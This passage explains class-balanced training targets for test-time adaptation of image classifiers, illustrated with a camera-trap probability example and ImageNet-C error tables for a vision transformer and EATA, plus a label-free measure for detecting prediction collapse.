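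Suppose four photos have probabilities of 90%, 80%, 70% and 60% for the hard species. These add up to 3, but an even mix of hard and easy species would give 2. The method therefore multiplies them by 2/3, doubles the probabilities of the easy species, and rescales each photo's probabilities to add up to 1. The results for the hard species are 75%, 57%, 44% and 33%, which add up to 2.09, and further rounds bring the total closer to 2. Prior correction does the opposite, raising the probabilities of classes that are common at the site. Here the rescaled values serve only as training targets, which keep the model from drifting towards a few classes. If all four photos show the hard species, the last two targets wrongly favour the easy species.

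A test on ImageNet-C used 100 images of each of 50 common classes and one image of each of the other 950, so the common classes made up 84% of the images. The common classes changed with each type of corruption. A vision transformer adapted at three speeds, set by the size of its updates.

| Speed of adaptation | Error without balancing | Error, balanced to an even mix | Error, balanced to the true mix |
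|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 86.8% | 48.1% | 46.1% |
| Medium | 48.3% | 42.9% | 42.5% |
| Slow | 47.5% | 49.1% | 48.2% |

Fast adaptation without balancing collapsed in two of three runs, and balancing prevented this. Slow adaptation did not collapse even without balancing, and adding balancing raised its error slightly. In a separate test, fast adaptation without balancing left an average gap of 73 points between the model's confidence and its accuracy, compared with 7 points when the targets were balanced.

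Balancing also helped methods that already select their images carefully. When the same 50 classes were common throughout five passes over the data, EATA's error rose from 58.1% in the first pass to 78.6% in the fifth. Its fifth-pass error was 48.7% with balanced targets and 43.3% with the true mix as the target.

To detect a collapse without labels, Amar and Lindenbaum calculate the effective number of classes in recent predictions, defined as e raised to the entropy of the average prediction. Error tended to rise as this number fell. At a skewed site, though, a low number may accurately reflect the class mix.

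The choice of target matters most when some classes never occur, as at a camera with five or six species. In another test, Amar and Lindenbaum used only 50 of the 1,000 classes and adapted slowly enough that EATA stayed stable. The even target kept assigning probability to the 950 absent classes. After five passes, EATA's error was 48.7% with that target, compared with 44.2% without balancing and 42.6% with the true mix.
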